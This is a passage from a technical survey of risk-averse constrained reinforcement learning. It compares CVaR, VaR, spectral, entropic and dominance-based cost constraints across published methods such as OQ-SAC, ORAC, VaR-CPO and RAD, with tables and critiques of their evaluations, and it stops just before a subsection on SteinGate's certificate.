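Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), did much better on some tasks. It has three quantile cost critics and penalises the average of the highest quarter of their predicted quantiles. To explore optimistically, it shifts each action towards higher reward and lower cost while collecting data, leaning towards the more favourable estimates where its critics disagree.

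Tetteh and Fleming fixed OQ-SAC's λ for each task, at 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, instead of adjusting it during training. The budget of 25 therefore never enters the training objective, and OQ-SAC penalises CVaR without constraining it. They chose a fixed λ after an adjustable one gave a reward of −628 in one run on the Ant task, where fixed values averaged 2,656.

In the four locomotion tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The navigation tasks now also include CarButton1, the button task with a car, and PointPush1, in which the robot must push a box.

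| Task | OQ-SAC reward | Worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian reward | Worst tenth | PPO-Lagrangian reward | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
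| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. No method was safe on any of the four navigation tasks, and OQ-SAC had a higher tail cost than SAC-Lagrangian on three of them.

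On PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming report that OQ-SAC's tail cost was 10.2 times its mean cost. This ratio can't exceed 10 when costs are non-negative, so the excess must come from rounding the mean to 20. At least 99% of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. This is a clear example of the mean cost staying within budget while the tail cost far exceeds it, although the robot also earned no reward.

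### The same result with mean cost

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the CVaR penalty was what made OQ-SAC safe on the locomotion tasks. On two of the tasks, they replaced the average of the highest quarter of quantiles with the average of all quantiles, which is the mean.

| Version | HalfCheetah reward | Worst tenth | Hopper reward | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
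| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| CVaR penalty, no exploration shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

The mean-cost version controlled the tail just as well. Its reward on Hopper was higher, but with three runs and standard deviations of about 400 to 550, that difference could be chance. On HalfCheetah, the full version had only half as much training. Tetteh and Fleming never removed the CVaR penalty and the exploration shift together, so either one might still have helped.

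The mean-cost version's success is less surprising because any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less satisfies a budget of 25 at α = 0.1. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four locomotion tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. The penalty was so heavy that the agent learned to avoid nearly all speeding, which left little cost in the tail.

A stricter limit on mean cost can also keep tail costs within budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian agents with a mean budget of 10 or 5 and tested them against a tail budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian produced policies that met the tail budget on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian's safe policy earned 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. These were single runs, so they don't show how reliably the approach works.

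HalfCheetah is also a weak test of tail control because its episodes can be very similar. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 548 and a tail cost of 581 there, so it was speeding in nearly every episode.

Tetteh and Fleming also ran a Gaussian WCSAC with λ fixed at 5. It was safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but had average tail costs of 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. These high tail costs can't be attributed to the normal approximation, because OQ-SAC used a λ chosen for each task while WCSAC used the same λ for all four. That λ may have been too high on Ant, since the reward there was −683.

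### Frequent safe episodes

Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control its tail costs when episodes that are both safe and high in reward are common. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. On HalfCheetah, every episode stayed within budget, with a median reward of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes stayed within budget, with a median reward of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

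Part of this pattern is true by definition. A policy whose CVaR at α = 0.1 is within budget must keep more than 90% of its episodes within budget, so a tail-safe policy with high reward will always have many safe episodes. The proposal would be more useful if a measurement taken before constrained training could be used to predict whether that training would succeed.

The shape of the cost distribution might provide such a measure. A SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had two clusters of costs, with 85 of 200 episodes above 250. On PointButton1, the costs were more spread out, and only six episodes were above 250. Two clusters may be a good sign, because the agent already has a low-cost way to behave and only has to use it consistently. But this compares two policies, and Tetteh and Fleming do not claim that the shape determines the outcome.

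They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run for each number. The standard task has eight.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

A high share of safe episodes does not guarantee a low tail cost. With two hazards, the six episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177. The share of safe episodes was nearly the same with four hazards as with sixteen, but the tail cost in one setting was almost five times that in the other.

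No navigation setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. The low λ of 0.06 may be part of the reason, because it made the penalty much weaker relative to reward than on HalfCheetah, where λ was 25. In navigation, 100 steps in a hazard count for about as much as 6 points of reward, out of roughly 27. On HalfCheetah, 100 steps of speeding count for 2,500, out of roughly 2,900.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge the main confound, that every success was on a locomotion task and every failure on a navigation task. The two families differ in many ways besides how common safe episodes are. A running robot can avoid all cost by staying a little below the speed limit, while a navigating robot has to find a new route through each layout. They also point out that λ was specific to each task, most results are based on three training runs, and each tail estimate averages only ten episodes.

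### Success on a modified PointGoal1

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports more encouraging results on navigation. It introduces ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted into OQ-SAC. ORAC trains its policy as WCSAC does, with an adjustable λ, but collects data with a more optimistic policy. The tests used ten training runs per method and 100 episodes per run. The budget was 10, and the number after each method's name is its risk level in training.

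| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Worst half | Worst quarter | PointButton1 reward | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

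On PointGoal1, ORAC met the constraint at both risk levels and kept over 90% of SAC-Lagrangian's reward. WCSAC came very close to doing the same. On PointButton1, ORAC met the constraint at α = 0.5, and both methods slightly violated it at α = 0.25.

The figures stop at the worst quarter, but they still bound the worst tenth. The total cost of the worst tenth can't exceed that of the worst quarter, which contains it, so its average is at most 2.5 times as high. For ORAC on PointGoal1, the worst tenth therefore averages at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. The lowest tail cost that Tetteh and Fleming found on their eight-hazard version of PointGoal1 was 4.4 times the budget.

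The two budgets are equally strict, since 10 in 400 steps and 25 in 1,000 are both 2.5% of the episode length. But the ORAC tests used five million training steps instead of one million, and their simulated time steps were longer, so the robot could presumably travel further in each one. Either difference could explain ORAC's better results, so Tetteh and Fleming's failures on navigation may come from too little training or a harder version of the task. It's too early to conclude that cost tails on such tasks can't be controlled.

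How the critic calculates CVaR mattered more than optimistic exploration. The original WCSAC averages the critic's upper quantiles. The paper replaced this with a version of the minimisation formula that fixes the threshold ν while training the policy and searches for the best ν separately. In a comparison with five training runs, the change lowered WCSAC's average cost over the worst half from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1, and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1. The WCSAC results in the table already include it. ORAC's further improvement on PointButton1, from 11.9 to 9.6, is small compared with the variation between runs.

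Exploration made a bigger difference in a guarded maze like the one Greenberg and colleagues used. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The short path meets a budget of 5 on average, but not under CVaR at α = 0.05. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. When it appeared in 10%, ORAC learned the long path in eight runs and WCSAC in three. SAC-Lagrangian never learned it. The new CVaR calculation failed completely in this maze, so the two risk-averse methods, ORAC and WCSAC, used the original one.

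The third test was CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent keeps a building at a comfortable temperature through occasional power cuts. Both risk-averse methods kept the cost of the worst 5% of episodes at about 700, within the budget of 720. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 773, which exceeded even its limit on the mean. But the tail was thin, with costs only about 12% above the mean, and the risk-averse agents' negative rewards were more than twice the size of SAC-Lagrangian's −606.

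### Tail methods with little tail data

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains on CVaR but lists only the mean cost in its tables. Its method, SL-SAC, adds random noise when training its reward critics, which is meant to make their estimates more robust. A quantile critic supplies the CVaR penalty at α = 0.5.

SL-SAC kept its mean cost below the budget of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its mean cost was the lowest of the six methods on seven tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1 per episode, every method exceeded the limit.

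We can work out some of the missing tail results because CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, which is twice the mean at α = 0.5. On seven of the ten tasks, SL-SAC's mean cost was below 12.5, so its CVaR, averaged over the training runs, must have been within budget. At α = 0.1, the bound is ten times the mean, which is within budget on only three tasks, all locomotion. On PointGoal1, where the mean was 16.9, the average cost of the worst tenth could be anywhere from 17 to 169.

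Hou and colleagues report a tail figure for BCPPO, but they calculate it from very few episodes. BCPPO constrains the mean cost, not the CVaR, and penalizes actions on which its five cost critics disagree. The multiplier λ applies to both the cost term and the disagreement penalty, so the penalty is zero when λ is zero. In the main tests, λ was above zero in only 14% of the recorded policy updates, and in only 0.1% of those on Ant.

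Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. They replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial cost: a small penalty for forceful actions plus a large penalty whenever the robot's observations, taken together, exceed a threshold. They report the average cost per step in the worst 5% of episodes. With 20 test episodes, that is the one highest-cost episode, and 20 episodes can easily include no rare disasters.

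No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest result, because being best on either measure is enough to achieve it. The confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in three of the 30 comparisons with other methods.

On the three navigation tasks, BCPPO and two methods that train on the tail had average tail costs below the mean-cost limit of 0.65, while PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS were all above 1.3. Most of this difference probably comes from something in the implementation other than attention to the tail. When Hou and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty in shorter tests, leaving only the control of mean cost, the tail cost was still just 0.36 on Button1 and 0.55 on Push1.

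Of the 175 trained policies, 18 (about a tenth) met the limit on average but exceeded it in their worst episode. Testing over more episodes might well have revealed more such policies.

### Differences between tests

The four papers differ in almost everything that affects a tail estimate.

| Work | Risk level in training | Reported cost | Training runs per method | Test episodes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
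| Tetteh and Fleming (OQ-SAC) | 0.25 | Mean and worst tenth | 3, or 5 on Walker2d | 100 per run | 25 in 1,000 steps |
| *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (navigation) | 0.5 or 0.25 | Mean, worst half and worst quarter | 10 | 100 per run | 10 in 400 steps |
| *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* | 0.5 | Mean | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Hou and colleagues | None; mean limit | Mean and worst twentieth | 5 | 20 per run | Average per step, set for each task |

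Published results for the same algorithm on the same task can differ widely. With the same budget, SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah had a mean cost of 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests and 7 in the SL-SAC paper. On PointGoal1, it had a reward of 25.4 and a mean cost of 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, compared with a reward of 15.0 and a mean cost of 20 in the SL-SAC paper. For navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming describe a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard, while the SL-SAC paper describes a cost in goal tasks that is proportional to how deep the robot is inside the hazard.

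A task's level number also affects its sources of cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, Goal1 has eight hazards and one vase that doesn't count towards the cost, while Goal2 has ten hazards and ten vases that do. We can therefore infer little about one level from a result on the other.

Training and testing also differ in discounting. OQ-SAC, ORAC and SL-SAC all train their cost critics with γ = 0.99, while the tests add up each episode's costs without discounting. Hou and colleagues' average cost per step differs from both measures, because an episode that ends early has a lower total cost but not necessarily a lower average.

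Too few training runs can make a method look better or worse than it is. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used ten runs, and found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), repeating five training runs changed the reward by up to 47%, and for four of the five, the costs of the original run and its repeat differed more than twofold at some point in training.

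A rule that requires every run to be safe is also harder to pass with more runs. A method that produces a tail-safe policy in 80% of runs would pass about half the time with three runs and about a third of the time with five. OQ-SAC's one failure on a locomotion task was on Walker2d, the only task where it had five runs.

Larger tests are possible, at least in simulation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested each method with ten training runs and 1,000 episodes per run, and reported the share of safe episodes and the largest violation. The worst tenth of each run therefore contains 100 episodes, compared with ten for Tetteh and Fleming, and the worst hundredth contains ten.

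## Alternatives to a single CVaR constraint

Other constraints can distinguish between policies that have the same CVaR. Some put more weight on the worst costs, some ignore severity, and some replace the budget with a comparison to another policy or distribution. We can compare these constraints on the three policies that have a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.1: the one-in-ten policy (a cost of 25 in a tenth of episodes), the one-in-a-hundred policy (250 in a hundredth) and the constant policy (always 25). We can then use Pareto costs to test the constraints on heavy tails.

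### Limiting a quantile

A VaR constraint limits how often episodes go over budget, but not by how much. Its main advantage is that VaR exists for every distribution. If costs have a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less, CVaR is infinite at every risk level, but a designer can still require that at most a tenth of episodes go over budget.

But VaR is awkward to train on, because going over budget is a yes-or-no event that may be rare. VaR-CPO, the algorithm of Tangri and Calliess, avoids counting such events. It relies on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any cost distribution with mean μ below d and standard deviation s:

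P(C ≥ d) ≤ s² / (s² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives, after rearrangement,

μ + s × √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

The left-hand side is the worst-case bound on CVaR from the discussion of Gaussian critics, so any policy that passes this test also satisfies the CVaR constraint with the same α and d. Tangri and Calliess call CVaR a conservative substitute for VaR, but their own substitute, the Chebyshev test, is even stricter. With α = 0.05, a budget of 100 and a mean of 50, a VaR limit would allow a standard deviation of 30 if costs were normal, while the Chebyshev test allows 11.5.

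In exchange, the test is sensitive to severity. At α = 0.1, the left-hand side is 25 for the one-in-ten policy and 77 for the one-in-a-hundred policy. The test also provides a training signal where CVaR is flat. If failures cost 100 and their probability falls from 24% to 11%, the left-hand side falls from 152 to 105, while CVaR stays at 100. But the test lacks VaR's main advantage, because the variance is infinite for a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less.

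To train on the variance, VaR-CPO needs the square of the total cost. If the total so far is y and the next step costs c, the square rises by c² + 2yc, so the increase depends on earlier costs as well as the current one. The first unit of cost adds 1 to the square, and the eleventh adds 21. VaR-CPO includes y in the agent's state and uses this increase, adjusted for discounting, as a step cost. The rest of the method follows CPO, the trust-region method for mean cost.

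The test is valid only while the mean is below the budget. The algorithm uses the squared form, (1/α − 1)s² ≤ (d − μ)², which a policy far over budget could satisfy by raising its mean further. When the mean reaches the budget, VaR-CPO therefore limits only the mean until the policy is back under budget.

Tangri and Calliess also bound how much an update can violate the test, but the bound is very loose. If γ = 0.99, the trust-region limit is 0.01, α = 0.1, the mean is 1 and the new policy's actions raise expected cost by at most 0.01 in any state, then the bound on how far the left side of the squared test can exceed the right is at least 560. With a discounted budget of 2.5, the right side is only about 2.

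In the first experiment, IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid. A snow tile costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.5. The 95th percentile of total cost must stay below 15. CPO and unconstrained PPO crossed the ice. CPPO, which uses CVaR, met the limit on average but still had violations. Only VaR-CPO stayed entirely on the snow.

On IcyLake, an exact VaR constraint would have given the same answer as the CVaR constraint. If a route of five or six tiles includes any fixed number of ice tiles, its total cost exceeds 15 more than 5% of the time. The reward for reaching the goal is also the same by every route. IcyLake therefore can't show how much reward an agent loses under the stricter CVaR constraint.

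In the second experiment, a four-legged robot had to run fast without draining its battery in more than 10% of episodes. With a large battery, VaR-CPO was the only method under which the robot never drained it during training. With a small battery, the untrained robot usually drained it, and only VaR-CPO both limited energy use and earned a competitive reward.

Tangri and Calliess emphasise that the robot learned this without experiencing failure. This was possible because energy use builds up gradually, so ordinary episodes show how close the robot is to the limit. Rare accidents often have no such warning signs. If a batch of episodes from the one-in-a-hundred policy contains no disaster, the mean and variance of its cost are zero and the policy passes the constraint. The battery task also suits VaR because an empty battery ends the episode, so no episode can go far over budget.

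### Weighting the quantiles

A spectral risk measure generalises CVaR's weighted average of quantiles. It allows any non-negative weights w(u) that never decrease as the level u rises and that integrate to 1:

spectral risk = ∫ w(u) F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Kim, Cho and colleagues train policies under constraints of this kind in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024). One of the measures they test has the weight 10u⁹ when α = 0.1. This measure is easy to interpret because it equals the expected highest cost in ten independent episodes. It is 16.3 for the one-in-ten policy and 23.9 for the one-in-a-hundred policy.

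Because the measure gives some weight to every level above zero, it also falls when failures become rarer. If failures cost 100, reducing their probability from 50% to 11% lowers the measure from 99.9 to 68.8. But it barely changes as the probability drops from 100% to 50%, so an agent that always fails still gets little guidance.

The weight never exceeds 10, the same maximum as for CVaR, so the measure gives nearly the same value to rare disasters with the same expected cost. A cost of 2,500 in one episode in a thousand gives 24.9, and 25,000 in one in ten thousand gives 25.0. Once a disaster is rare enough, its contribution to any measure with a maximum weight is proportional to its probability times its cost, as with CVaR. A weight without a maximum, such as 1/(2√(1 − u)), penalizes the rarer disasters more. It gives 25 for the one-in-a-hundred policy, 79 for the one-in-a-thousand disaster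 and 250 for the rarest one. But the resulting measure is infinite for every Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less, whereas measures with a maximum weight need only a finite mean.

#### CVaR at several levels

A spectrum that rises in steps gives a weighted average of CVaRs at different risk levels. With equal weights on α = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the risk is 25 for the one-in-ten policy and 137.5 for the one-in-a-hundred policy.

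The designer can instead set separate limits, for example a mean of at most 10, a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 and a CVaR of at most 100 at α = 0.01. Of the three policies, only the one-in-ten policy meets all of them. Separate limits are easier to interpret, because a low risk at one level can't compensate for a high risk at another. But each limit needs its own multiplier λ, and each CVaR limit also needs its own threshold ν. Getting the same number of episodes in the tail also takes ten times as many episodes at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.1.

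#### A global guarantee, for small problems

Kim and colleagues approximate any spectrum with a step function and give each step its own threshold. The minimisation formula assigns each episode a penalty that rises more steeply as the episode's cost passes each threshold. In the half-and-half example, the penalty rises by 5 per unit of cost between the two thresholds and by 55 per unit above the upper one.

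As with a single ν, the search for the best thresholds may have many local optima, so Kim and colleagues train a probability distribution over thresholds instead of following a gradient from one starting point. The distribution shifts towards thresholds whose policies earn the most reward after a penalty for violations. They train the policies for different thresholds at the same time.

They prove that this method converges to a globally optimal policy, whereas Chow and colleagues had proved convergence only to a locally optimal one. The proof of global optimality assumes that there are finitely many states (including accumulated cost), actions and candidate thresholds, and that at least one policy stays strictly within the limits.

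Approximating a smooth spectrum with a step function also introduces an error. For a maximum cost of 1 per time step, γ = 0.99 and a maximum weight of 10, the bound on this error is 1,000 divided by the number of steps in the function. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.25 would therefore take 4,000 steps, though the actual error is probably much smaller than the bound. CVaR has no such error because its spectrum is already a step function.

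Kim and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking robots, with CVaR constraints at α = 0.25 and five training runs per method. It earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed below the cost thresholds on every task. They think this is probably because only their method guarantees optimality. But the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, and it requires the agent's state to include accumulated cost, which they removed to keep the comparison fair. Better optimisation in practice is a more plausible explanation. Their training curves show average cost per step, which is a poor measure of tail costs.

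WCSAC with a quantile critic earned more reward on the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the cost thresholds. Kim and colleagues attribute this to averaging the CVaR of the remaining cost over visited states, because that average can be lower than the CVaR of the whole episode's cost. The two-step example with the careful and quick actions shows the same error.

A further test on the point-robot goal task compared spectra directly, using risk levels that gave similar average costs and running each policy for 500 episodes. The gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles of cost was widest under CVaR and narrower under the two spectra that keep rising within the tail. This is consistent with CVaR letting an agent accept higher costs in the very worst episodes in exchange for lower costs in other bad ones, but the result comes from only one task.

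### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) gives extreme costs far more weight. As *Entropic Value-at-Risk parity for tempered stable returns* (2026) defines it, following a 2012 paper by Amir Ahmadi-Javid, it is

EVaR(C) = inf over u > 0 of (log E[exp(uC)] − log α)/u.

The EVaR formula comes from the Chernoff inequality, P(C ≥ z) ≤ E[exp(uC)] × exp(−uz). Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for z gives, for each u, a cost that an episode reaches with probability at most α. EVaR is the lowest of these costs. It is at least as high as CVaR and no higher than the highest possible cost.

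The table compares it with the other measures at α = 0.1. The "Chebyshev" column is the left-hand side of Tangri and Calliess's test. The Pareto costs start at 1.

| Cost | VaR | CVaR | Expected worst of ten | Chebyshev | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 in one in ten | 0 | 25 | 16.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 250 in one in a hundred | 0 | 25 | 23.9 | 77 | 160 |
| 2,500 in one in a thousand | 0 | 25 | 24.9 | 240 | 1,081 |
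| Pareto, index 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | infinite |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 12.6 | infinite | infinite |

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is finite only if E[exp(uC)] is finite for some positive u, where C is the cost. This rules out every Pareto tail, however light. The probability of a cost near z falls only as a power of z, while exp(uz) grows exponentially, so their product grows without limit and E[exp(uC)] is infinite for every positive u. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) states that EVaR can't be applied to such distributions.

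Capping the cost makes EVaR finite, but an EVaR constraint would then depend mostly on the designer's choice of cap. With a Pareto index of 3 and a cap of 1,000, only one episode in a billion reaches the cap. The CVaR is 3.2, but EVaR is at least 130. Raising the cap to 10,000 increases EVaR to more than 940 and leaves the CVaR at 3.2.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) doesn't remove the flat region for two-valued costs either. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021) describes EVaR as strictly monotone, which would mean that it falls whenever some outcomes improve and none get worse. This can't be true for all distributions. If failures cost 100 and happen in more than a tenth of episodes, the CVaR over the worst tenth and the highest cost are both 100, and EVaR at the same level lies between them. Reducing failures from 50% to 11% therefore leaves EVaR at 100.

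CVaR and EVaR are both the highest average cost one can get by reweighting the episodes within a limit. CVaR caps every weight at 1/α, while EVaR limits the relative entropy of the weights, which allows a few very large ones. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) uses Rényi entropy to define a family of measures between the two, indexed by an order p. Order 1 is CVaR and infinite order is EVaR. Order 2 gives the Chebyshev expression, provided that none of the weights it implies is negative. These measures are coherent for costs with a finite p-th moment (*Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, 2026), so a designer who expects a Pareto index of about 1.5 could use order 1.2 and get a finite value.

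EVaR is less developed as a training constraint than CVaR. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) includes it in a method for objectives and constraints that use coherent risk measures, and notes that an earlier gradient method needs an explicit formula that is known for CVaR but not for EVaR. For a fixed u, the constraint is E[exp(uC)] ≤ α × exp(ud), so an agent that tracks its accumulated cost could in principle train on it. The gradient would be noisy, though, because at the best u for the one-in-a-hundred policy, a disaster counts 177 times as much as a harmless episode.

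### Improving on a reference policy at every quantile

All these measures reduce the cost distribution to one number. First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions instead. Policy A's cost is stochastically smaller than policy B's if, for every z, A's cost is no more likely than B's to exceed z. Equivalently, no quantile of A's cost is higher than the same quantile of B's. A's mean cost, VaR, CVaR and spectral risk are then no higher than B's, at any risk level.

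This condition is demanding, since a policy that improves a million episodes and makes one worse can fail it. The one-in-ten policy meets it against the constant policy but not against the one-in-a-hundred policy, which has a positive cost less often. The comparison also requires a reference policy, and if the reference has disasters, the new policy may have them too.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply the idea to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on human preferences, uses a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds a limit on the mean cost, as scored by a cost model that learns which responses people find more harmful. An episode is a single response to a prompt, and its cost is a score that can be negative.

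Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the limit on mean cost with a comparison to the model before this training. It defines

improvement = ∫ (Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u))⁺ du,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the quantiles of the reference's and the new policy's costs, and requires the improvement to be at least κ.

#### The missing half of the constraint

The positive part in this formula means that quantiles where the new policy is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference always costs 10, and the new policy costs 0 in 99% of cases and 500 in the other 1%. The improvement is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the new policy passes with κ = 9, although its worst cases cost fifty times as much as the reference. The improvement would still be 9.9 if those cases cost 50,000.

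Enforcing dominance would require the deterioration, ∫ (Q_new(u) − Q_ref(u))⁺ du, to be zero. Here it is 0.01 × 490 = 4.9. RAD's constraint does not limit this quantity, and can even be weaker than the limit on mean cost that it replaces. For example, if each disaster cost 50,000, the new policy's mean cost would be 500, above any sensible limit on the mean.

Chittepu and colleagues also introduce a version that multiplies the gap at each level by a weight w(u). Their theorem says that

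fall in spectral risk = weighted improvement − weighted deterioration.

This is correct, but it guarantees a fall of κ only if the deterioration is zero, and zero deterioration is the dominance that the constraint was supposed to produce. With CVaR weights at α = 0.1, the example has a weighted improvement of 9 and a weighted deterioration of 49, so it passes with κ = 9 even though its CVaR rises from 10 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues write that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges, but they do not report it separately.

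Requiring improvement to exceed deterioration by at least κ would close the gap. By the same theorem, this requirement is equivalent to a spectral risk constraint whose budget is κ below the reference's risk.

#### How RAD trains

RAD treats the improvement as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the smallest average penalty. Moving probability from a cost x of the new policy to a cost y of the reference has a penalty of (y − x)⁺. For two equally long lists of costs, sorting both and matching them in order minimizes the average. If the new policy's costs are 1, 9 and 20 and the reference's are 4, 10 and 12, the penalties are 3, 1 and 0, and the improvement is their average, 4/3.

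A sorted match changes abruptly when costs swap order, so RAD adds a small bonus for spreading the match over several pairs, which makes the result smooth. It computes the match with Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of the matching table until both have the required totals.

In each update, the model writes two responses per prompt, and RAD computes quantiles from the pooled cost scores. Each response then receives a bonus for every improved quantile at or above its own cost. In the example, a response with a cost of 0 receives the full bonus, while responses with costs of 11 and 500 both receive nothing. Training therefore discourages disastrous responses somewhat, but no more strongly than it discourages slightly harmful ones.

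#### Results on language models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven weightings and three runs for each. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. The remaining cases were ties.

| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
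|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF's responses were safe 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference. Most of the gain over the reference therefore comes from using a separate cost model at all.

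The uniform version is the closest match to Safe RLHF, since both concern average cost, and it did no better. This suggests that any advantage RAD has comes from weighting the tail, not from dominance. The CVaR version shows this most clearly, with a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a clearly lower CVaR, as intended. The CVaR, VaR and linear versions scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, while the other four roughly matched it.

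These results are encouraging for tail weighting and suggest that the loophole did little harm here. But the cost model used to score the responses as safe was also used to train the models, and RAD used a different policy-gradient algorithm from Safe RLHF. The HarmBench margins are at most ten percentage points, while standard deviations across runs are up to about 17 points on individual entries.

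### Comparing costs with a reference distribution

SteinGate, which Chemingui and colleagues developed as a rival to EVO, compares the policy's costs with a distribution that the designer writes down.

The method first divides each episode's cost by the budget and clips the result at 1. Many episodes have zero cost and every violation becomes 1, so a smooth density alone can't describe these values. The reference distribution therefore combines a point mass at 0, a point mass at 1 and a smooth density between them.

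To compare a batch of episodes with this reference, SteinGate adds up three penalties:

- the shortfall, if fewer episodes cost nothing than in the reference;
- the excess, if more episodes reach the budget than in the reference;
- a measure of how far the costs in between depart from the smooth curve.

The last of these is a kernelised Stein discrepancy. For a density p and any suitable smooth function f, the average of f′(x) + f(x) × (log p)′(x) is zero when x follows p. When x follows another distribution, the average is non-zero for some f. The discrepancy is the largest such average over a limited class of functions, and one can calculate it from pairs of sampled costs without estimating the density of the policy's costs.

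SteinGate then computes a certificate,

U = risk of the reference + λ × total penalty,

where "risk" is the average of a function h that rises from 0 to 1 as cost approaches the budget. Here λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. If U is at most a chosen limit ε, the next update only pursues reward. If it is higher, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

#### What the certificate establishes

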